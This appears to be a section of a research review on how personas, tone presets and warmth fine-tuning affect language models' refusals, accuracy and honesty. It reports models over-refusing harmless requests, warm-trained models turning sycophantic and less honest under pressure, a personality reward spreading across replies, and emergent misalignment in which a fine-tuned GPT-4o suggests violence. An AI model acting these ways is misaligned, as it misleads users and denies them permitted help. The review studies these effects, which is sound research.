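The two Llama-2 models account for most of the average refusal rate on the offensiveness task. Without them, it falls from 14.68% to about 5%. Later Llama models refused far less. Llama-3.2-3B is less than a quarter the size of Llama-2-13B, so the improvement can't come from greater size and probably comes from changes in training. But all three Gemma 2 models refused more often on the offensiveness task than the first Gemma models, which hardly ever refused.

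Refusals also depended on the identity. Averaged across models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for a Black person, 12.3% for a White person, 8.4% for a transgender woman, 8.3% for a Muslim, 4.3% for a man and 4.2% for an able-bodied person. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues say that vulnerable groups are particularly affected. The high rate for White people doesn't fit that description well, and suggests that some models refused more often whenever the prompt described someone as Black or White. Other models refused more often for different identities, such as Qwen1.5-32B, which refused most often for non-binary and transgender people.

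### Have researchers overestimated persona effects?

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the effect of personas on refusals has been overestimated. Their main evidence is a ranking of how strongly each factor influenced refusals, in which the model came first, then the task, the persona and the wording. However, the choice of model will dominate any such ranking when some models never refuse and others refuse 87% of the time. A developer has usually chosen a model already and wants to know how a persona will affect it.

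A comparison with persona-free prompts is more useful for that purpose, and the team made one for the offensiveness task. The first column below is the rate with a persona minus the reported gap.

| Model | Refusals without a persona | Refusals with a persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B | 74.98% | 87.36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.37% | 23.45% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 0% | 17.27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.03% | 13.18% |
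| Gemma-2-27B | 0.02% | 3.80% |

Llama-2-13B fits the conclusion that persona effects are small, because it refused three quarters of the time even without a persona. But almost all the refusals by Qwen1.5-32B and the two Gemma models appeared only with a persona. The team's regression also shows large effects. Changing the persona from an atheist to a Black person multiplied the odds of refusal by about 14, while changing the task from logic to politeness multiplied them by about 8. These results don't support the conclusion in general, although the newest Llama and Qwen models did refuse very rarely with any persona.

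A better reason for doubt is that the persona was in the question ("would a Muslim person classify it as offensive or not offensive?") rather than in a system prompt. The persona-free prompt told the model to classify the text. Predicting how a group would judge a text is a different task, and a model could reasonably decline to generalize about the group.

The list of refusal phrases also included "no" followed by a comma or full stop, so an ordinary answer such as "No, a Muslim person would not find this offensive" would count as a refusal. The persona-free prompts were less likely to produce such answers because they were commands, not questions.

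This problem may have inflated some of the largest gaps. With the three wordings that allowed open-ended replies, Qwen1.5-32B's refusal rate was 52% and Gemma-2-9B's was 40%. Since each wording appeared about equally often, nearly all of both models' refusals came from those three. When the prompt asked for only a label, the models may have stopped refusing because the format left no room for a refusal, or they may have stopped beginning ordinary answers with "no".

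The regression results are consistent with this. Across all models and tasks, the odds of a refusal were about five times as high with an open wording that included "would a Muslim person classify" as with one that began "A Muslim person would label", which is harder to answer with "no". The team didn't check its counts by hand, so we don't know how many of the replies were real refusals. Llama-2-13B's refusals need a different explanation, because its refusal rate with the open wordings was 74%, below its overall average.

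### Fictional characters in long conversations

Prompts that describe a fictional character add values and a personality as well as an identity. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight characters, including a vampire, a conceited hunter and HAL 9000, the computer that turns against a spaceship's crew. A system prompt described the character and told the model not to reveal that it was an AI. HAL's description included a refusal as a catchphrase: "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

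Each conversation ran for more than 100 rounds of one message and one reply. The user interviewed the character in half the conversations and made ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans, in the other half. The team then cut each conversation off at ten points, from beginning to end, and added a test request at each one. The 450 test requests included harmful ones, such as how to kill a neighbor, and harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python script (stop a running program).

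At the start, models playing characters refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones than the same models without a persona. An overall refusal rate would partly hide these changes because they push it in opposite directions.

Refusals of harmful requests then rose as the conversations got longer, until they were at least as common as without a persona. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire, at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully but refused the same question after 102 rounds. Refusals of harmless requests rose during the interviews and fell during the conversations about ordinary tasks.

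Refusals of harmful requests probably rose because the persona wore off. The models' replies became less like the character's and more like their normal replies, and by the last round 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the two. But this doesn't readily explain the interviews, where the models already refused too many harmless requests and then moved further from their normal behavior.

The scoring made some characters look more dangerous than they were. The judge model counted only explicit refusals, so a joke or a change of subject counted as an answer. For example, when playing Michael Scott, the hapless boss from a television comedy, Gemma 3 4B responded to a question about sniping a politician with advice about exposing the politician's failings. The judge applied its rule consistently, agreeing with a human rater on 49 of 50 replies.

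Adding a persona made less difference in larger models, as the conditional view predicts, but it still made some difference even in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers who test a persona only on the first message of a conversation will therefore get refusal rates that don't hold later.

Refusal and persona also appear to be linked inside models. Zhong and Li (2026) found that whether a chat model refuses depends on its internal representation of persona (*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*).

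### Safety monitors and experts

A role can contain direct instructions about refusing. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, roles such as safety monitor, mathematician and software engineer. Each role came in three lengths, from a bare label like "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens.

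The full safety-monitor role raised refusals from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts that try to trick models into giving harmful replies. The test had only 79 prompts, so the increase was 14 refusals. The bare label, "You are a safety monitor", added seven refusals.

The full description instructs the model to look for hidden intent and to maintain "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content". The increase in refusals therefore shows that the model followed this instruction, not that a change of voice altered its decisions. The description also instructs the model to avoid refusing harmless requests, but Hu and colleagues didn't test any, so the model may have become better at recognizing harm or just more likely to refuse any request.

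The effect also varied between models. When Hu and colleagues matched the role to the task, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on the same benchmark rose from 19.0% to 29.1%, while Mistral 7B's stayed at 68.4%. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused almost nothing with or without a persona.

Expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a bare label and 66.3% with a full description. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes a model concentrate on following instructions instead of recalling facts. They also report that models trained more heavily to follow system prompts had larger drops in MMLU accuracy and larger increases in refusals. If that holds more widely, it complicates the conditional view, because training a model to follow instructions better may also make its decisions depend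 more on the persona. But six models are too few to establish a trend.

It is unclear how much knowledge the models lost, because the team scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, the method that produced large swings in Hua and colleagues' template tests. One result looks like another such swing. When the prompt described Llama 3.1 8B as a highly capable and helpful assistant, its accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the prompt probably changed which letters the model favored rather than removing its knowledge of social science. The same description lowered its accuracy on a group of miscellaneous subjects only from 74.2% to 68.0%.

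Hu and colleagues also tested written answers, which a judge model scored out of ten. Expert roles lowered the coding score by 0.65 points and raised the score for extracting information by the same amount. Each category had only ten questions, so changes of this size could be due to chance.

Other evidence suggests that expert roles can reduce accuracy. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that telling Phi-3 Mini to answer as a practicing physician lowered its accuracy on medical exam questions from 48.0% to 26.5%. Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B showed similar drops. A developer who added such a role to one of these small models just to make it sound professional would also make its medical answers worse.

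### Has anyone tested a voice alone?

Nobody appears to have published a test that changes only the voice of a current commercial model and measures how its decisions change, so the separable view's central case is untested in public. Simo, in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, repeated OpenAI's claim that its presets change only style, but the company doesn't seem to have published results for each preset. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a reviewer spent a weekend with the tone settings and found that they changed the replies instantly, but the reviewer was judging how ChatGPT sounded and didn't measure its decisions.

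Several experiments come close to testing this. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a recent commercial model, with prompts for different "conversational styles". But the most sycophantic style made the model much less likely to criticize users or keep disagreeing with them, so the prompt changed what the model would say as well as its tone. Ibrahim and colleagues tried system prompts that ask for warmth, but on older models.

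Personality prompts have a similar problem, because they may ask for the behavior that the experiment measures. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that agreeable personas made 13 open models more likely to endorse users' opinions, although some models were less sycophantic with an explicit persona than with a generic prompt. But an agreeable person tends to agree as well as speak pleasantly, so the prompt may have asked for agreement. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) found that making models less conscientious lowered their scores on tests of knowledge and truthfulness, but a model that plays a careless person well should make more mistakes.

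Other studies changed the user's tone, not the assistant's. In *Mind Your Tone* (2026), GPT-4o answered 80.4% to 82.6% of 50 questions correctly across five tones, from very polite to very rude. GPT-5-nano scored at least 99.2% in every tone, which leaves little room for an effect. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that rude prompts sometimes lowered accuracy for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout, but had no significant effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. These results are weak evidence that tone in general does little harm to accuracy, but they don't show what happens when the assistant is told to be friendly or blunt.

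The closest test of an assistant's voice is Adeyemi and Rossi's *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), in which models answered in clipped "caveman" language. This cut the cost of most of the commercial models they tested by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, so developers have a financial reason to want a terse assistant.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether brevity also affects accuracy. The study gave 17 leading models either a neutral system prompt or one asking for short answers, with several wordings of each so that the result didn't depend on a single phrase. The questions covered real facts and misinformation, some of it from satirical websites. Asking for short answers significantly affected 11 of the 17 models and lowered their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%.

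One question in Le Jeune and colleagues' tests was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections. The story was false, so a good reply has to say so, which takes more words than naming a country. Models told to be brief may therefore have left out the correction along with the padding. If so, a terse voice can be neutral on questions with short correct answers and still make a model more likely to accept a false premise. They tested models from early 2025, and it isn't known whether a current preset such as ChatGPT's Efficient has the same effect.

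## Does training a model only for tone leave its substance alone?

Fine-tuning a model for a warmer tone can make it less accurate. In a 2026 experiment, five models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often after such training. Researchers disagree about how much of losses like this comes from the warmth and how much from fine-tuning itself, but a developer who trains for tone gets both effects.

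### Five models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. The conversations were split equally among six categories, including factual questions, coding, advice and refusals, so that the models wouldn't become warm on only one kind of task or lose the ability to refuse. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

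The team measured warmth by using GPT-2, a small language model, to compare how likely a reply was after phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it was after phrases such as "The stranger said". The trained models' warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then leveled off, so the team tested each model after two passes. Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

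The test had 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was right. Before the training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across models and subjects. Afterwards, they were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. For example, when asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm version of Mistral Small replied that many people believe he did escape.

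The 7.43 points are the average effect after adjusting for model and subject. At least seven in every hundred answers must therefore have changed from right to wrong, and more if any changed from wrong to right.

The team also added a sentence about the user to each question. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

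In another version, the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London. Both sets of models made more errors than when users stated no belief, and the warm models made more errors than the others in both cases. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the 2025 preprint of the study, puts the gap at 7.6 points without false beliefs and 11.0 with them. Sycophancy, meaning that the warm models were more easily swayed by what the user believed, therefore accounts for only about 3.4 of the 11.0 points.

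### Where the 10 to 30 points come from

The study's abstract gives a much larger effect, a rise in errors of 10 to 30 points. That range describes the worse results and not the average. The preprint lists the loss of accuracy for each model in each situation, averaged over the four subjects. These are the losses, in percentage points, for three of the situations:

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Sad user with a false belief |
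| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |

The loss was at least 10 points in about a third of the combinations of model and situation, and nearly all of those involved Qwen or Mistral. GPT-4o mostly lost between 2 and 8 points.

The effect of sadness also varied more across models than its average suggests. Compared with plain questions, questions from sad users greatly increased the loss for Qwen and both Llama models but reduced it for GPT-4o and Mistral. A developer who tested the small Llama model only on plain questions would have found almost no harm and missed a 13-point loss with sad users.

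### Did the rewriting change only the tone?

These results are evidence about presentation only if the warm training replies gave the same answers as the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the replies, telling it to preserve every factual detail, leave code and equations alone, and add little length. But they compared only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the full set, or some 200 replies, could still have been unfaithful.

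A more serious doubt concerns what GPT-4o was told to add. Contractions, a casual style and the word "we" are plainly matters of tone. Reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings are less clearly matters of tone, because they can be part of the answer. Suppose someone asks whether to quit a job after a bad week. A reply that lists the pros and cons favors quitting more if it also says that wanting to leave makes complete sense. A model trained on thousands of such examples may learn to approve of what users say as well as to sound friendly.

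The experiment is still a fair test of what happens when developers try to change only the tone, since many would write their training data this way. But it can't show that changing the tone would have caused the errors if every decision in the training data had stayed the same.

### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of what is in the data. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on a "cold" version of the conversations, with concise and unemotional replies. Compared with the original models, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 percentage points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

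The cold models also reduce the doubt about lost facts. According to the preprint, the team made the cold replies by stripping the warmth from the warm ones. Any fact that GPT-4o garbled while adding warmth would probably have been wrong in the cold replies too, yet the cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The cold models don't reduce the doubt about validation, because the cold rewriting removed validation along with the friendly tone. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth.

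The warm models generally kept their knowledge. Most scored about the same as before on the multiple-choice test MMLU and on school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B had the clearest drop, from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU, while GPT-4o fell slightly, from 84.3% to 82.2%. The errors appeared mostly in free-text replies, which leave more room for a warm manner to affect the answer. A developer who checked only standard benchmarks could easily have concluded that the training was neutral.

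The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. The largest change was a fall from 95.4% to 93.5% for Llama 3.1 70B. Refusals of ordinary questions changed more. For example, the Llama model mentioned earlier almost stopped refusing medical questions. The team left refusals out of its accuracy figures on every subject except conspiracy theories, so a model that started answering hard questions it used to refuse could have looked less accurate even if it still got all the same questions right.

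Fewer refusals can't explain much of the loss, however. Across all five models, refusals on the medical prompts fell from about 2.1% to 0.4%, so even if every newly answered question was answered wrongly, the error rate would rise by less than two points. Some of the fall may not be real, because the team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI", and a warm model may decline in other words.

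Reply length explains little of the effect of warmth training. The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies were slightly more likely to be wrong, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

Finally, the team asked for warmth in a system prompt instead of training for it. The effects were weaker and less consistent. On plain questions, accuracy fell 4.1 points for Qwen 2.5 32B and rose 4.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B. When the user stated a false belief, Qwen's accuracy fell 9.3 points and Llama's hardly changed. For Qwen, at least, some of the harm occurred without fine-tuning.

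### Training on replies that nobody rewrote

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, October 2026) argues that Ibrahim and colleagues blamed the wrong cause. It attributes the declines to distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model trains on and the tasks it is then given. Long conversations with ChatGPT are unlike short factual questions, so a model trained on those conversations may get worse at answering such questions, whatever the tone of the replies.

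To test this, they built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each on the original ChatGPT replies, and separately on replies rewritten with Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth prompt. Three of their eleven tests reused the earlier study's question sets, and the table shows the change in accuracy on those three, in percentage points.

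| Model | Questions | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Misconceptions | −9 | −9 |
| | Trivia | −2 | −6 |
| | Medicine | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Misconceptions | −9 | −6 |
| | Trivia | −5 | −9 |
| | Medicine | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Misconceptions | −3 | −2 |
| | Trivia | −14 | −5 |
| | Medicine | −10 | −9 |

The models lost about 6 points on average after training on either kind of reply. Training on the warm replies did more harm in four of the nine comparisons, less in four and the same in one. The pattern was similar on other tests. On school mathematics, for example, the DeepSeek model lost 27 points after training on the original replies and 23 after training on the warm ones.

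Without the tone-free control, all of these losses would have looked like effects of warmth. Shi and colleagues go further in their abstract and say that warmth is not the root cause, but in their discussion they more cautiously attribute the damage to both the mismatched data and the choice of tone.

Their result doesn't show that style and substance are separable. The models' answers changed for the worse, whether the cause was the warmth or the fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tuned on ordinary chat data just to adjust the voice would have had the same problem.

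### Why the two controls disagree

Cold training did little or no harm to Ibrahim and colleagues' models, while training on unrewritten replies clearly harmed Shi and colleagues' models. One likely reason is that Shi and colleagues trained their models more. They used 15,870 conversations once, while Ibrahim and colleagues used 1,617 twice, so Shi and colleagues' models processed nearly five times as many conversations. Their open models also had twice the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. These differences may have caused substantial forgetting in Shi and colleagues' models but little in Ibrahim and colleagues' models.

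The replies differed too. Shi and colleagues' control used unedited ChatGPT replies from a dataset published in 2023, while GPT-4o had edited the cold replies to be direct and concise. The cold style may have helped, since Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose by 4 to 8 points after cold training. If so, comparing warm models with cold ones overstates the harm of warmth.

Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in both studies. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train a cold version of it, and it was the one whose MMLU score fell sharply. Its results fit Shi and colleagues' explanation well. The results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, the 70-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4o fit it less well, because all three did worse after warm training than after cold training on the same conversations.

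The tests also differed in how much warmth could affect the answers. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free text. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, and required an exact match for trivia, so a warm model that paraphrased the right answer could lose points. Their sycophancy test asked about opinions on politics, philosophy and research, not facts. Before any training, all three models agreed with the user more than 93% of the time, which left almost no room for warmth to increase sycophancy.

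The two findings are therefore compatible. Training on a lot of chat data can make small models less accurate whatever the data's tone, and training on a little warm data can make larger models less accurate when the same amount of cold data doesn't. Neither team ran the experiment that would best separate the causes, which is to train the larger models on original, cold and warm replies and then compare all three versions' free-text answers to prompts in which users express sadness and false beliefs.

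Shi and colleagues also compared Ibrahim and colleagues' warm system prompt with one that asked for direct answers without emotional language. With the warm prompt, GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, though the exact-match rule may account for some of the drop. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 55.0% to 42.6% on medical questions but rose from 39.0% to 64.6% on school mathematics, perhaps because the longer prompt led it to write out more reasoning. When a prompt asked GPT-4o-mini to be warm only in emotional conversations, its trivia score was 74.6%. But its counseling replies then scored lower for empathy than they did with the unemotional prompt, so it kept its accuracy partly by not being warm.

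### Warm training on questions like the test

If mismatched data caused the losses, training on data closer to the tests should reduce them. Shi and colleagues built a second training set of 4,803 examples, mostly from the same kinds of questions as their tests, such as medical exams and school mathematics. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies, one warm throughout and the other in an "adaptive" tone that was direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for people seeking emotional support.

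On misconceptions, trivia and medicine, uniform warmth now changed accuracy by no more than 3 points for any model. This supports the distribution-shift explanation, but it doesn't show that warmth was harmless, because training on similar questions could also have offset a loss caused by warmth.

Honesty scores did fall. The test first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. The table gives the share of honest replies after each kind of training.

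| Model | Before training | Chats, original replies | Chats, warm replies | Test-like questions, warm | Test-like questions, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Uniformly warm replies to test-like questions lowered honesty in all three models, from 0.50 to 0.27, 0.31 to 0.22 and 0.68 to 0.55. With 125 questions, Qwen's drop could be due to chance, but Llama's drop is too large to be chance.

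Shi and colleagues didn't train on a tone-free version of these examples, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from warmth. That control matters because, in the chat data, the warm versions of Llama and DeepSeek were also less honest than the untrained models, but the versions trained on the original replies were even less honest.

The adaptive models were more honest than the uniformly warm ones in every case, so the choice of training replies mattered. But GPT-4o wrote these replies from scratch instead of rewriting existing ones, and a firm reply to a mistaken user probably contains a correction that a warm reply may leave out. The comparison therefore varies the content of the replies as well as their tone.

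The honesty score also depends on which requests a model complies with. One question is a request for a persuasive article proving that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. A model that can correctly state that the landing was real but writes the article anyway appears dishonest, although it may only be following instructions.

Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of emotion by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to 1,664 of their test questions. The warm versions of Llama and DeepSeek were hardly more affected than the originals. On trivia, emotional sentences lowered the original Llama's score by 4 points and the warm version's by 5. This conflicts with the large effect of sadness that Ibrahim and colleagues found in the same Llama model, but Shi and colleagues' averages mix four emotions, and most of their factual questions were again multiple-choice.

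They also trained one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded empathy. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of five, while trivia accuracy and honesty each fell by about 6 points. This was a single run without a control, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the trade-off isn't specific to imitating rewritten replies.

### Warmth without sycophancy

Researchers have also tried to adjust warmth and sycophancy separately inside a model. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, used activation steering, which leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activity while it runs. At a given layer, that activity is a long list of numbers, *x*. Averaging the lists for sycophantic examples and subtracting the average for non-sycophantic ones gives a direction, *u*. The usual method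 then moves every list along that direction:

steered *x* = *x* + α*u*

A positive α makes the model more sycophantic and a negative α makes it less so. A second direction controls warmth in the same way. If the two directions are similar, moving away from sycophancy also makes the model less warm.

Ogasawara and colleagues therefore switched to coordinates in which each trait has its own axis, so that they could set the model's position on one axis without moving it along the other. They tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, by giving it pairs of replies and recording which one it favored.

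| Steering | Favored the sycophantic reply | Favored the warm reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both, usual method | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, separate axes | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Steering the model to be warmer did not make it more sycophantic, but it already favored the sycophantic reply 85% of the time. Steering it to be less sycophantic removed more than half of its warmth. Using separate axes for warmth and sycophancy restored just under half of the lost warmth.

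Part of the difficulty was that hardly any of the examples were warm without being sycophantic, even though Ogasawara and colleagues had designed them to isolate one trait at a time. This scarcity gives some support to Ibrahim and colleagues' suggestion of training on warm but honest disagreement, which the conditional view also recommends. However, the experiment measured which reply the model favored, not whether its factual answers were right.

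### Narrow training that spreads

Training can also have effects far from its intended target. The clearest example in a released product is ChatGPT's goblin habit, described earlier. OpenAI audited its training data and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality favored replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other replies to the same problem.

OpenAI had given this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of goblins became more common in those replies, they increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never offered Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

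The goblins were only a matter of style, but they show that what a model learns in one voice can spread to others. If a reward for friendliness happened to favor agreement, the same process could spread agreement to every personality, though OpenAI's account gives no sign that this has happened.

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task leads to harmful behavior on unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4o, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, suggested violence as a way to make quick money. The paper also lists reports of misalignment after training on harmless data, including data that expressed unusual aesthetic preferences.

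A taste in art or music is content, not presentation, so these reports don't test whether tone can be neutral. They matter here because a preference for unpopular art seems at least as remote from safety as a friendly voice does. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) repeated Woodruff's aesthetic experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. After the model was trained on unpopular preferences, 5.88% of its coherent replies were misaligned.

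Gupta and colleagues argue in their June 2026 paper that research of this kind needs stronger evidence, and they offer the 5.88% as a baseline for what harmless but unusual training data can do. They don't conclude that odd tastes give a model bad values. Fine-tuning may simply wear away some of the model's earlier safety training, much as Shi and colleagues think it wears away factual knowledge.

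The misalignment rate is also uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues scored identical replies with different judge models and slightly different cutoffs, it ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They note that many studies use only about 50 questions, and some fewer than ten. Domingues and colleagues add that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

The effects of fine-tuning don't always spread this way. For twelve of the thirteen harmful datasets in their benchmark, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on harmless replies to the same prompts, and those models showed almost no increase in misaligned behavior.
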